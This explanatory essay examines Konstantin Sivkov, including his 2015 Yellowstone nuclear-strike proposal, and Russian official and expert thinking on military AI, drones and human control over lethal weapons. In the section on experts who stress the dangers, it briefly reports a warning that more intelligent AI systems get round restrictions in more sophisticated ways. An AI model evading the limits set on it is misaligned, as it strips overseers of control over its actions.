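# Konstantin Sivkov's Commentary and Russian Thinking on Military AI

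## Who Konstantin Sivkov is and what he argues about robots and war

Konstantin Valentinovich Sivkov is a retired Russian naval officer, a doctor of military sciences and a regular guest on Russian political talk shows. In 2012 he became a columnist for *Voenno-Promyshlenny Kurier* (the *Military-Industrial Courier*, or VPK), a defence weekly that foreign specialists read for clues to Russian military thinking, including how Russia intends to use robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in war. President Vladimir Putin made that subject famous in September 2017 when he said that the leader in AI would rule the world.

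Sivkov had a military career and writes in a bellicose tone, so foreign readers can easily assume he speaks for Moscow. Whether he does depends on his standing, where he publishes, and what he has said about machines, though there is little evidence on this last point.

### From the navy to the newspapers

Sivkov comes from Krasnodar, in southern Russia. According to *Konstantin Sivkov*, a profile on the website of the journal BRIQ, he graduated from the Popov naval school of radio electronics in 1976 and served in the Soviet navy until 1985. He completed the Naval Academy's command course in 1987 and then lectured on the command of naval forces. In 1992 he finished the main course at the Military Academy of the General Staff, which trains senior officers, and stayed on for doctoral work. From 1995 to 2007 he worked at the General Staff's Centre for Military-Strategic Research.

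*Sivkov Konstantin Valentinovich*, an entry in a database on information warfare, gives a similar biography and lists him as a "suspect". It dates his doctorate to 1996 and his turn to geopolitics to 1999, and places him at a research centre of the Moscow City University of Management in 2007. BRIQ gives his rank as retired admiral, but the database entry gives no rank, so it is best not to use the title.

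Sivkov worked for twelve years in the General Staff, the central planning body of the Russian armed forces. He left five years before he began writing columns for VPK. He trained in radio electronics, naval command and strategy, and neither biography mentions any research on robotics.

He has since become a media figure as much as a scholar. OpenSanctions' *Konstantin Valentinovich Sivkov*, an entry in a public sanctions database, describes him as a columnist for Tsargrad TV, a conservative Orthodox channel, and lists him under "propagandists". OpenSanctions links the entry to a Ukrainian government register and to the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. Both oppose the Kremlin, and the label reflects their view that Sivkov spreads its message, but it does not show whether the defence ministry takes his advice.

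### Two academies and a weekly

Sivkov's titles come from two bodies that call themselves academies. Neither is the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific institution.

Sivkov was president of the Academy of Geopolitical Problems from 2013 to March 2015, but foreign readers have little reason to treat that position as a government post. The academy's best-known president, Leonid Ivashov, held the office before Sivkov and returned to it at the end of March 2015. Ivashov is a retired colonel general who ran the defence ministry's department for military cooperation from 1996 to 2001, yet he later broke publicly with the Kremlin. On 31 January 2022, three weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he condemned Putin's "criminal policy of provoking a war" and called on him to resign. He issued that statement as chairman of the All-Russian Officers' Assembly, not on behalf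 of the academy.

His present title carries more weight in military circles. Lenta.ru's *Доктор военных наук рассказал о заслуге России в борьбе с Западом* (2026), a news item of 10 September, identifies him as deputy president for information policy of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences (RARAN), a learned body for weapons science. OpenSanctions also lists him as a full member. The remarks that Lenta.ru took from his interview with the news site KP.RU fit his information policy role. Sivkov said that the united West was no longer united and that Russia could take some of the credit. He pointed to an election victory of the AfD, a German right-wing party, and to quarrels between the United States and Europe. He also said that London and Washington were fighting each other, that the Americans needed Moscow's help to defeat a British grouping in Ukraine, and that the fighting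 at the front served to defeat the West, not Ukraine.

Lenta.ru paired Sivkov's comments with an earlier statement by Putin that Western countries had tried to defeat Russia and failed. The two men agree that the West is losing. In these statements, only Sivkov describes a battle between London and Washington, and Lenta.ru presented this as his opinion, not as a position of RARAN or the government.

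RARAN's members do not all hold the same views, and they publish under their own names. Durnev and Kryukov, two officials of its scientific and organisational department, published a forecast of future war with the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy institute. They expect cyber warfare at the strategic level and long-range precision strikes on economic infrastructure at the operational level, the level of whole campaigns. On the battlefield, they expect massive use of autonomous weapons on land, in the air and at sea. Sivkov holds office in the same academy, but their article is evidence only of their own views.

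VPK, the weekly where Sivkov had his column, published industry news, technical features and polemics. It is known abroad largely for a February 2013 article on the changing character of war by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. Robots were a regular topic. In September 2019 Aleksei Bytev and Lyudmila Smirnova wrote there about strike systems with AI, under a title about man's departure from the battlefield. In November 2019 VPK reported on plans for firing trials of the Marker, an experimental combat robot, and in April 2020 Oleg Falichev asked whether the Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a heavy strike drone, would be able to hunt. This mixture explains why foreigners read the weekly, but it also means that publication there is little evidence of a writer's authority. Gerasimov's article mattered because of the office he held, and the weekly's columnists did not have that authority.

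### The Yellowstone article

In 2015 VPK printed the article that made Sivkov known abroad. He argued that NATO was moving towards Russia's borders and that Russia had to strengthen its weapons and strategies against the West, including the option of "complete destruction of the enemy". For that purpose he identified two geological weak points in the United States. Most English-speaking readers learned of the idea from reports such as Business Insider's *A Russian 'Doctor of Military Sciences' says Moscow should just nuke Yellowstone*, which relied on a Sydney Morning Herald translation.

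One target was the supervolcano under Yellowstone National Park. Sivkov wrote that geologists believed it could erupt at any moment, so a fairly small push would be enough to set it off. In his account, a megaton-class munition, with the force of about a million tons of TNT, could start the eruption, and the United States would cease to exist as a country. The other target was the San Andreas Fault in California. He claimed a nuclear explosion there could raise a tsunami along the coast and wreck the country's infrastructure.

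Sivkov's geological argument is weak. Yellowstone has had three violent eruptions in 2.1 million years, leaving only two intervals for estimating when a fourth might come, and the translated passages include no calculation of how an explosion at the surface would set off the magma below. The San Andreas Fault runs mostly on land and its two sides slide past each other, while great tsunamis usually come from faults that lift the sea floor. The strategic objection is that a Yellowstone eruption could also harm Russia. Business Insider cited a television documentary that said such an eruption would dim the sun and cause a worldwide volcanic winter.

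The article shows how Sivkov reasoned about a stronger opponent. He looked for a single point where a small effort would have an enormous effect, rather than proposing to match NATO ship for ship or tank for tank. Russian strategists call the broader idea an asymmetric response, in which the weaker side counters the stronger by cheaper or different means. *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, 2023), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes the usual version, in which Russia should develop capabilities that make its rivals' high-tech weapons economically unjustifiable. Russia could wage that economic contest for decades without fighting, whereas Sivkov's version works only as a threat of annihilation. The two versions have little in common beyond the admission that Russia cannot win by matching its rivals weapon for weapon.

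Foreign outlets gave readers little help in judging Sivkov's influence. Business Insider put "Doctor of Military Sciences" in quotation marks, as if the degree were doubtful, and introduced him as "the Russian president of the Academy of Geopolitical Problems", which a hurried reader could mistake for a reference to Russia's president. The article then described Putin's show of military strength since the annexation of Crimea and cited a remark by the American senator John McCain that Putin wanted to restore the Russian empire. It did not claim that the Kremlin shared Sivkov's plan, but the order of the paragraphs could suggest this. OODA Loop, a security news site that reposted a few lines from another report, more accurately called him a "geopolitical analyst" and VPK a "trade newspaper". Neither outlet cited any reaction from a Russian official. Both also identified him as president of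 the academy, but his presidency ended in March of that year.

### Robots and the terms of the debate

No article by Sivkov on robots, AI or autonomous weapons has been identified by title and date. The two biographies do not name one, and Business Insider, OODA Loop and Lenta.ru attribute no statement on the subject to him. He may well have written about combat robots as a columnist at a weekly that often covered them, but until such a text is found, any account of his views on the subject is a guess.

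His choice of words would also matter. In Russian military writing, "robotization" means replacing or supplementing soldiers and crewed weapons with machines, which may be remote-controlled or act by themselves. Definitions of "robot" vary as widely. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, collects Russian definitions from several decades. The 1983 *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary* defines a robot as an automatic machine with sensors and a control unit that can take over some or all of a human operator's functions. In 2015, Igor Denisov of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency for military technology, still counted remote-controlled platforms as robots. In 2019, P. A. Dul'nev and three colleagues, writing in the General Staff's journal *Military Thought*, limited the term to a system with AI that functions independently of a human and follows a program it creates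 itself.

An army that buys remote-controlled tracked vehicles with machine guns is already robotizing in Denisov's sense, but it has hardly begun under the definition of Dul'nev and his colleagues, who sorted machines by how much they can do alone. A programmed robot carries out a fixed plan, an adaptive one adjusts itself within a set of known situations, and an intelligent one organizes its own actions in real combat, which leaves the human in a largely passive role.

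In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human control means that a person can decide on, supervise or stop the use of force. Decision support is software that sorts data, makes forecasts or recommends a course of action while the commander decides. A single system can combine autonomy with human control. Thomas describes Unikum, a Russian control system that can run ten robots at once. It assigns them roles, sends them to favourable positions and searches for targets on its own, but a human operator is responsible for the attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

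### Three meanings of "representative" and three questions

Calling Sivkov representative of Russian thinking can mean that he agrees with official policy, that he influences it, or that he is typical of Russian experts. Agreement is the easiest to test, since it requires only comparing his text with an official one. His remarks of September 2026 agree with official policy on the decline of the West, but they are not about machines. Showing influence would require evidence such as an official citing him or a programme following his advice; a doctorate, a seat in RARAN or a column in VPK is not enough. Showing that he is typical would require comparing him with other experts. Even regular agreement with the government would not show that he is influential or typical.

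The comparison also needs a subject, and three questions divide Russian writers on military machines more usefully than a general enthusiasm for technology does.

Marcinek and Han distinguish replacing soldiers from augmenting them with better tools, and they conclude that the Russian military leans towards replacement. In 2017 S. Popov reported in the Russian *Army Journal* that robots were expected to make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. This share of equipment does not measure how many soldiers would leave the field, and a remote-controlled vehicle still needs an operator. Some scholars, such as Vasily Burenok (2025) in *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotization of the Battlefield"), turn directly to robotization to remedy the failings of existing weapons. Sivkov's view on how far machines will replace soldiers is unknown.

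Sivkov is also not known to have said whether a human must keep the decision to kill. In 2019 Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin wrote that only a human, working by remote control, was trusted with the decision to open fire, but they were describing the practice of the time, not necessarily endorsing it. Marcinek and Han think that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems once these become technically feasible. Sivkov's Yellowstone article shows his readiness to contemplate mass destruction, but not whether he would let a machine choose the target.

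In 2015, Sivkov argued that Russia should answer a stronger rival with a nuclear strike on a geological weak point. Marcinek and Han found a growing consensus in Russia around a different answer, in which AI and robots provide a cheap but capable force. Sivkov might welcome such a force because he favors small efforts with large effects, but he might equally think it a distraction from the nuclear arsenal.

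## What Putin and the defence ministry have said and done about AI

On 1 September 2017, Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which became his best-known remark on the subject. He was holding an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on the first day of the school year, and pupils across Russia followed it by video link. He also told them that AI was the future of Russia and of all mankind, and that it brought enormous opportunities along with threats that were hard to foresee.

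Foreign accounts often omit the rest of Putin's remarks. He said it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side would have to surrender once the enemy had destroyed its drones.

This is weak evidence of a military plan, because Putin was encouraging teenagers to study science and named no weapon, budget or deadline. His line about ruling the world can be read as a warning about a foreign monopoly at least as easily as a statement of Russian ambition. His promise to share also committed Russia to little, since Russia was not in the lead and still isn't. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, cites an assessment from Moscow's Higher School of Economics that Russia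 is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Sokolov is a Ukrainian military analyst with no reason to flatter Moscow, but the estimate comes from a Russian state university.

### From leadership to sovereignty

Putin approved the national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. It runs to 2030 and is largely a civilian document about research, training, computing power and use in the economy. His later speeches put less emphasis on leading the world in AI and more on avoiding dependence on other countries. In November 2025 he told an AI conference hosted by Sberbank, the state-owned bank, that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable", and he ordered a central headquarters to direct the industry. The government had a proposal for it by December. According to Sokolov, the headquarters would push generative AI into every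 industry and region, which is also mostly civilian work.

The first Russian law on AI came into force on 1 September 2026. According to the Russian service of The Moscow Times, it has two categories of approved model. A model counts as "sovereign" only if developers build and control it inside Russia. A "national" model may contain foreign or open-source components as long as the servers and data stay in the country. The second category allows for Russia's considerable reliance on foreign technology, including in the armed forces. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that Russian developers were adapting foreign models such as Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA for military use on closed networks.

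The State Armaments Programme for 2027–2036, which the Kremlin finalised in late December 2025, is better evidence of military intent than anything Putin told the schoolchildren. Sokolov says it calls for AI in strategic nuclear forces, space, air defence, communications, electronic warfare, command systems, robots and some other weapons. He sees a danger of experiments with AI in nuclear command. He may be right, but "AI in strategic nuclear forces" could equally mean navigation for the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, and we cannot tell from the phrase alone whether software would have any part in a decision to launch.

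### The ministry's institutions

The Advanced Research Foundation is the oldest of the bodies behind this effort. Russia created it in 2012 to fund risky defence research, much as DARPA does for the Pentagon. It is a state body outside the defence ministry. Its best-known products are the prototype robots FEDOR, a humanoid that flew to the International Space Station in 2019, and Marker, a combat robot. Neither has become standard army equipment.

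In 2018 the ministry opened ERA, a research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea where conscripts with technical degrees work alongside defence companies. ERA uses Platform-GNS, a software kit for building neural networks that recognise objects in images. An aviation research centre developed the kit, which is free for defence firms, ministry organisations and universities. CSIS reports that an engineer can use it to prepare data, train a network and test it without writing code, and that one version specialises in spotting ground targets from the air. The kit probably matters more than FEDOR because many design teams can use it.

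The defence ministry announced a department for AI development in August 2022 to speed up the use of AI in weapons. The department has produced little public output. Responsibility for the digital programme now lies higher up, with a deputy minister. In the first half of 2026, the ministry appointed deputy heads for digital transformation throughout its central command bodies, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in July.

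In 2025 Russia added a new branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Its deputy head, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, has said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of all fire missions in Ukraine and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. Those are a commander's figures for his own branch, but they explain why the ministry's interest moved from showpiece robots to the software that runs drones. In early 2025 Russian military scholars conceded that the country still had no full system for managing drones and was up to two years behind Ukraine. That September the ministry convened a technical council to design one.

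### Belousov's programme

Andrei Belousov, an economist who became defence minister in May 2024, has spoken about AI regularly and in increasingly practical terms. At the Army-2024 arms forum that August, he named four conditions for success in modern war. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Minister Says Robots, AI Key to Defeating West* (2024) lists them as advanced weapons, trained personnel, a management system that uses AI, and new tactics with drones and robots. He argued that only the combination gives "a full advantage over the enemy", so the headline puts more emphasis on robots and AI than he did.

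At the ministry's year-end meeting on 17 December 2025, he said that units had begun to receive drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation, and that volumes would rise exponentially in 2026 (TASS, *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*, 2025). He expected AI to help commanders at every level decide more efficiently.

On 23 June 2026, at a meeting with Putin, he told graduates of military and security academies that the forces were actively introducing AI, robots and integrated control systems. The state broadcaster Vesti reported that he told the graduates to improve the tactics for using them. On 29 June he told a group of war correspondents that military AI was one of the ministry's priority projects, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

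He was more specific at that second meeting. He said AI has two main uses at present: recognising images and locking on to a target, and navigation. Neural networks have to learn from examples, so the ministry was installing a data-collection system in every force grouping and putting the data in a common store. Vesti quoted him as saying that AI for air defence was one of seven projects due by the end of the year, with at least one civilian company taking part and a result expected by November.

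The data drive had begun a year earlier. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of enemy losses to drones, and that August staff of the "Centre" grouping showed him software that gathered operators' reports automatically. According to CSIS, the software links each video to the operator's personal number, which makes results harder to inflate and lets instructors track each pilot's progress. The same footage is then used to train AI models. CSIS considers the ministry's film of the visit mostly propaganda but still thinks it shows some real work. That seems fair, since an army that only wanted to impress foreigners would be unlikely to start with record-keeping.

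### The statement of 24 November 2026

Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister in charge of digital and technological development, told the newspaper Kommersant that AI had become a key factor in gaining a military advantage, according to the ministry's television channel, Zvezda. He said the possession and quality of AI would largely determine superiority over an enemy in future.

His reasoning is more modest than the headlines. He expects future wars to be fought simultaneously on land, in the air, on water, in space and in the information sphere. Zvezda quoted him in a second report as saying that each of these produces huge amounts of data, which an army will find extremely hard to process without AI. This argument does not require robots to replace anyone, and it is the strongest form of the official case because an army that sorts its information faster will usually strike first.

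Shcherbinin divided military AI into command of forces, control of weapons and everyday work. For everyday work, a system of several AI agents searches regulations, summarises long documents and creates tables. More than 1,400 people had used it the previous day. Kommersant reported that the ministry has also installed a reference system built on a large language model in its confidential network.

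The largest project he described is Svod, a set of linked digital services that gives troops a shared picture of the air, electronic and engineering situation and lets neighbouring units pass targets to one another. Belousov had ordered all the groupings to have it by September 2026. Shcherbinin said that all six were using it by then "to one extent or another", which could mean very limited use, and that the task now was to add users and train instructors. Only the ministry has judged whether the deadline was met. An earlier tactical control system reached production by 2018 but failed in the field because of unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming, so caution about Svod is reasonable.

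### Who decides

AI has two main uses in Russian doctrine, according to CSIS, which drew on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. The first is processing video, radar, sonar and radio signals from sensors. The second is helping commanders make decisions. Software would forecast how fast and how far an advance might go and what losses it would involve, then draw up alternative courses of action for both sides on a map. The commander would choose among them and be responsible for the choice.

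Russian specialists rate image and signal processing at 6 to 9 on the nine-point scale of technological maturity, and text processing at 1 to 3. Text matters because Russian officers spend over 55 percent of their planning time drafting and approving documents. The low rating for text already looks out of date, given the language-model systems that Shcherbinin described, although summarising regulations is very different from forecasting a battle.

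Shcherbinin's statements are consistent with the doctrine. He insisted that Svod is not an automated command system, and the Serbian edition of the state outlet Sputnik reported him as saying that only commanders make decisions and give combat orders. He was speaking only of Svod, not of every system the ministry is testing. He also said that some AI was undergoing combat trials. Kommersant, which conducted the interview, described it as AI for analysing the situation, but RIA Novosti described it as AI "for decision-making" in battle. Someone who read only the RIA Novosti report could conclude that Russia was letting AI make command decisions.

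It is harder to say how much control people keep over the weapons themselves. An operator may pick out a tank for a drone to lock on to and follow through jamming, or the drone may recognise tanks and pick one itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Belousov's phrases "automatic target acquisition" and "locking on" could describe either. CSIS found that Russian drone forces still relied on human control with limited autonomy, which suggests that operators chose the targets for most of the drones then in service.

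A commander's authority can also weaken without disappearing. In Glaz/Groza, a widely used Russian targeting program, a drone operator marks a target with one click and the software calculates the coordinates and firing data. An officer then passes these to the guns. People act at two points, but the process now takes minutes instead of hours, so they have less time to question what is on the screen.

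### Russia and a treaty on autonomous weapons

In international talks, Russia accepts the principle of human control over autonomous weapons but opposes a treaty that would enforce it. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018) set out its reasons ahead of a UN conference in Geneva. Russian diplomats argued that there were no working examples or agreed definition of such weapons, and that existing international law already applied. Moscow preferred a French and German proposal for a non-binding political declaration on human control.

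The argument from definitions still has force, as the difficulty with Belousov's phrases shows. The argument that the weapons do not exist is weaker now, partly because Russia itself has delivered self-guiding drones. Russia's votes at the UN have not changed. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, with only Belarus and North Korea joining Russia against it. Russia voted no again in 2025, as did the United States.

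A government can consistently tell its commanders to keep the decision themselves and its diplomats to keep the law as it is, because it may sincerely want human control today and also want to be free to drop it. But if a rule exists only in Russian doctrine, the ministry can rewrite it on its own, and foreign governments cannot check whether it has.

### Sidyakin's forecast

On 26 October 2026 Alexander Sidyakin, who chairs the State Duma's committee on digital development, told the business daily Vedomosti that Russia's next war would be a war of AI with minimal human participation.

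Sidyakin's committee handles laws on data and technology. It does not command troops or write the armaments programme, and a separate committee handles defence. The rest of his argument, as the Russian service of The Moscow Times summarised it, concerned his committee's own work. He said Russia needed its own models, better handling of large databases and rules for training AI on Russian data. Predicting a frightening war strengthens the case for such laws. His forecast shows that a senior legislator is comfortable talking this way in public, but it is weak evidence of what the General Staff intends. Four weeks later Shcherbinin was describing software for ordinary soldiers, which would be an odd investment if the army expected to do without them.

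### Sivkov and the official line

The first of the three questions is how far machines will replace soldiers. The ministry's recent statements lean towards giving soldiers better tools. Belousov counts trained people among his conditions for victory, and the ministry's main software projects all have human users. This fits poorly with Marcinek and Han's conclusion that the Russian military favours replacement, though drones may well reduce the number of soldiers at the front while their operators work further back. Sidyakin is the only official discussed here who plainly predicts replacement.

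Russia's official position is that commanders decide whether to kill, but that no treaty should require this. Sivkov has no known position on this question or on replacing soldiers with machines.

Sivkov and the ministry can be meaningfully compared only on the third question, how to answer a stronger rival. In August 2024 Belousov described the war in Ukraine as an armed confrontation with "the collective West", and Sivkov spoke of the same enemy in September 2026, as any loyal commentator would. They differ on the means, since Sivkov's 2015 plan relied on a single nuclear strike at a geological weak point. The ministry keeps its nuclear forces and wants AI in them, but it says it also wants superiority in conventional fighting, which it is pursuing with cheap drones, borrowed models and a very large collection of battlefield video.

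## What Russian military scholars and civilian experts argue

Russian specialists mostly agree that drones have changed war, but they disagree about how much AI adds to drones and how much control people will keep over drones that use it. Officers and engineers write mainly about what machines could do for the army, while lawyers and philosophers worry more about who will be responsible for the results.

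### Burenok and the case for robots

Vasily Burenok has made the most developed case for robotization. He is a reserve major general who once headed the defence ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which studies what weapons the forces should develop and buy. In *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (2021), Anya Fink identifies him as president of RARAN, the academy where Sivkov is now a deputy president. Burenok's 2025 article lists only his doctorate and professorship, so he may have since left the post. Fink also lists a 2018 article on "smart weapons" that he wrote with Durnev and Kryukov, the two RARAN officials who expect massive use of autonomous weapons. The academy thus has a small circle of authors who write about military AI, but Sivkov is not known to be one of them.

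In an article that Fink reviewed, published in *Military Thought* in April 2021, Burenok complained that Russian journalists and military writers call almost any automated system AI. In his view, a system is AI only if it can make decisions under great uncertainty and with incomplete information, and can improve its own software when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee. He thought the confusion was harmful because people who mistake a control system for AI may never build AI.

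Burenok expected weapons to be easier to automate than command. A weapon has a narrow task, so engineers can write an algorithm for it. Situations in battle do not repeat, so no set of algorithms can cover everything a commander faces, and for now automation can only prepare the information a commander uses to decide. This is close to the ministry's position that commanders decide, but Burenok's reason is technical and would no longer apply if machines became good enough.

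Burenok listed nine military uses for AI, from checking equipment and planning deliveries to cyberattacks and propaganda, and five problems that developers still had to solve. They had to put political and military knowledge into a form that computers can use, model how people reason in combat, and let soldiers talk to a machine in ordinary language, even when their lives are at risk. They also needed control algorithms that use a constant flow of new data, and systems that learn as they work. Conversing with machines in ordinary language still looked daunting in 2021, but large language models have since largely solved that problem. Burenok ended by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms were taking humanity down "a very risky path".

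The war made Burenok more impatient. In his 2025 article on robotizing the battlefield, he wrote that planners had been completely wrong about the role of crewed weapons. By his account, tanks can no longer break through defences and now serve as heavily armoured guns firing from cover. Troop carriers bring infantry to the battlefield but cannot support the assault. The nets and cages that protect vehicles from drones also make their weapons less effective. Attack helicopters fire with their noses pulled up, which he thinks has more psychological than military effect. Ordinary transport can get no closer than 20 to 40 kilometres to the front, and soldiers have to carry the wounded back by hand, so too many die because of the delay.

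His solution is to take people out of the machines. He expects assault squads of remote-controlled robots in the near future, perhaps including robot dogs with rifles, grenade launchers or machine guns. He wants new designs for unmanned armoured vehicles, because a tank converted to remote control is as easy to destroy as before. He also wants cheap lasers or similar weapons to counter drones, and unmanned delivery of supplies by air and land.

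He thinks people also slow things down, now that the time between spotting a target and checking the strike has shrunk to minutes or even seconds. He would therefore hand as much of the analysis and preparation of decisions as possible to AI. He says "preparation", which leaves the decision with a person, but he also asks researchers to find ways to reduce the operator's role further.

The hardest research task he sets is making robots fight in groups. He says nobody has yet achieved this for real combat tasks in unpredictable conditions. Military specialists would first write a library of scenarios and test them in simulation, on firing ranges and in exercises. When an order arrives, the control system would find the scenario that fits best, simulate the battle repeatedly and choose a plan. This approach is hard to reconcile with his 2021 argument that situations in battle never repeat.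 A group of robots is easier to direct than an army, and the simulations would allow some adjustment, but he does not explain what the robots should do when no scenario in the library fits.

Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, a more senior advocate of AI, heads the General Staff Academy, which trains Russia's senior officers. His enthusiasm for AI therefore probably reaches more future commanders than Burenok's research tasks do. According to Fink, he wrote in January 2021 that the forces should introduce self-learning AI for purposes ranging from intelligence and weapons control to strategic forecasting and decision-making. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites him among the sources for an estimate that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective, a range so wide that it looks more like a guess than a measurement.

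Some technologists go further than either general. The Centre for Strategic Research North-West, a St Petersburg think tank, forecast in a March 2026 presentation that the distance over which forces can operate will grow exponentially once one person can direct many machines at a time. Mikhail Lipatov, who develops robots with AI, told a Channel One talk show in September 2026 that some systems already prepare flight missions and control fire, while some drones already decide whether to hit an object. He said AI could direct combat without people once developers join the two, perhaps within a year. Lipatov builds such systems and has an incentive to be optimistic about them. His remark about current drones is more important than his forecast because it is plainer than anything the ministry has said.

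Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, a roboticist whose work Burenok cites, told Zvezda in October that he also expects AI to manage the battlefield, but with soldiers and crewed vehicles still on it. AI would coordinate them with autonomous robots.

### Cheap drones before clever ones

*The Digital War Is the New Reality*, by Ruslan Pukhov and Yuri Baluyevsky, makes the best-known case for treating AI as secondary. Pukhov directs CAST, a Moscow defence think tank, and Baluyevsky was chief of the General Staff from 2004 to 2008. They argue that small, cheap components and better networks made drones widespread on the battlefield, and that AI "will likely remain secondary for a long time". Their main example of a network is Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which let even small drones operate at a theoretically unlimited range.

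So many drones watch the battlefield that an army can no longer gather troops in secret. Both sides spread out thinly, and the area in which anything that moves can be destroyed extends dozens of kilometres behind the front. Pukhov and Baluyevsky cite Russian statistics from early 2025 in which drones account for more than 70 percent of military casualties. A tank protects its crew while they fire at targets they can see. They think drones and guided weapons have made it unnecessary to get so close, which is a more fundamental problem for tanks than poor protection. Burenok would give the tank's job to an unmanned vehicle, whereas Pukhov and Baluyevsky think much of the job has disappeared.

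They do not expect soldiers to disappear. Their future army has assault infantry in armoured fighting vehicles of 30 to 40 tons, supported by drones and connected by a network. They call the American Bradley the ideal vehicle for the war in Ukraine.

Their low ranking of AI applies to the present more than to the future. They expect swarms controlled by a single operator and drones that attack autonomously, and they write that computing power will determine the strength of countries more than territory or resources will. They also expect Russia to fall behind the world leaders in computing power in the medium term, because it lacks the skills, the factories and a large enough market. Russia would then be badly placed to benefit if AI does become central.

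Other officers see machines as a modest part of how war is changing. Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov and two colleagues wrote in *Military Thought* in 2022 about the economic, diplomatic and psychological pressure that countries apply before the fighting starts. They listed unmanned and robotic weapons as one feature of future conflicts, alongside special forces and small mobile units. CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022) includes the article and says that it reflects much of the thinking among Russian military writers. In October 2026 an analysis in Kommersant likewise called AI and drones part of a large transformation of war rather than a revolution, although its headline said that AI could encourage the wide use of nuclear weapons.

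### Experts who stress the dangers

In a 2018 article, Vadim Kozyulin of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy sorted the dangers into three groups. The first is the loss of human control over the use of weapons, which could put civilians at risk and leave nobody clearly liable for unlawful killing. The second is damage to strategic stability, meaning that neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. Kozyulin feared that precise, fast and autonomous weapons would let countries carry out strategic tasks without nuclear weapons, and would tempt them to use small nuclear weapons for tactical tasks. The third is the shrinking time for decisions. As computers take over the analysis, he wrote, people may be left with a single button to approve the machine's decision.

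At a seminar on 2 April 2026, he said that a ban on autonomous weapons was impossible and that they could comply with humanitarian law, according to PIR Center (2026), the Moscow security institute that hosted him. He insisted that people bear all the responsibility because they keep indirect control, but he also said that people already carry out commands issued by AI. Both statements may hold in law, but it is hard to see what control people have when they are following a machine's instructions. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a commentator at the seminar who works for the technology company Evocargo, warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that more intelligent systems get round restrictions in more sophisticated ways.

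Kozyulin repeated the point about responsibility to Lenta.ru in October 2026, this time describing it as Moscow's position. The Washington Post had just reported that Russia and the United States had removed provisions on human control from a draft agreement in Geneva. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the deleted text included requirements that AI systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

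Lipova (2021), in *Машина против человека* ("Man against Machine"), surveyed the Russian and Western debates on lethal autonomous systems for a Moscow State University journal. Among the Russian legal scholars she covers, V. N. Plaksa argued that such weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters, so people must supervise them constantly, and that they can comply with the law only if they are predictable and reliable. N. A. Sinyaeva considered any removal of people from the decision to kill potentially dangerous. A. Yu. Skuratova and E. E. Korolkova acknowledged that robots could save soldiers' lives and might behave more humanely than frightened people, but noted that a machine without empathy could also be exceptionally cruel.

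Lipova found that Russian and Western experts agreed on the main questions, and that both thought existing humanitarian law could not deal with these weapons. The Western debate was much livelier and paid more attention to ethics, while the Russians concentrated on practical legal problems. Many Russian scholars disagreed with their own diplomats, at least about whether the law was adequate.

The ethical argument does have Russian supporters. In *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the philosopher Ekaterina Gnatik (2024) argues that if nobody can follow how an AI system reached its conclusion, nobody can properly check that conclusion, and trusting it automatically would be reckless. Yet AI weapons, she adds, also leave the operator less time to think. She therefore sees the greatest threat in the move from robots that follow clear algorithms to "intellectualized" weapons,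 because that move removes people from the decision. Gnatik wants to keep the person in the system, while Burenok, who describes the same loss of time, wants to make the system faster.

Hawkish media commentators can also find AI alarming. In November 2026 Yuri Knutov told the weekly Argumenty i Fakty that AI was more frightening than atomic weapons, and forecast when androids would replace soldiers.

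### Seven assumptions from a decade of journals

Puranen and Kukkola compared Russian and Chinese writing more systematically. Their Russian texts came mainly from a database of military and security periodicals and covered January 2014 to mid-October 2024. They added foreign-policy journals and used official documents, leaders' statements and news articles as background. They marked each reference to AI, grouped the references by theme and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs that underlie a country's idea of war.

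They found seven on the Russian side:

- AI will make command faster and better informed.
- Robots will fill the battlefield.
- AI can give a weaker country an asymmetric advantage.
- Information superiority decides wars.
- AI changes the quality of military power.
- AI affects nuclear deterrence.
- Russia needs its own AI to remain a sovereign great power.

The evidence for the seven assumptions is uneven. Puranen and Kukkola acknowledge that Russian authors do not often connect AI with asymmetric response explicitly, and that some of this reading comes from Western scholars. They do not say how many texts support each assumption, so readers cannot tell whether nearly all Russian authors share it or only a prolific minority. One assumption is that AI brings a revolutionary change in military power, but Puranen and Kukkola conclude overall that Russians see AI more as a new tool than as something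 that transforms war.

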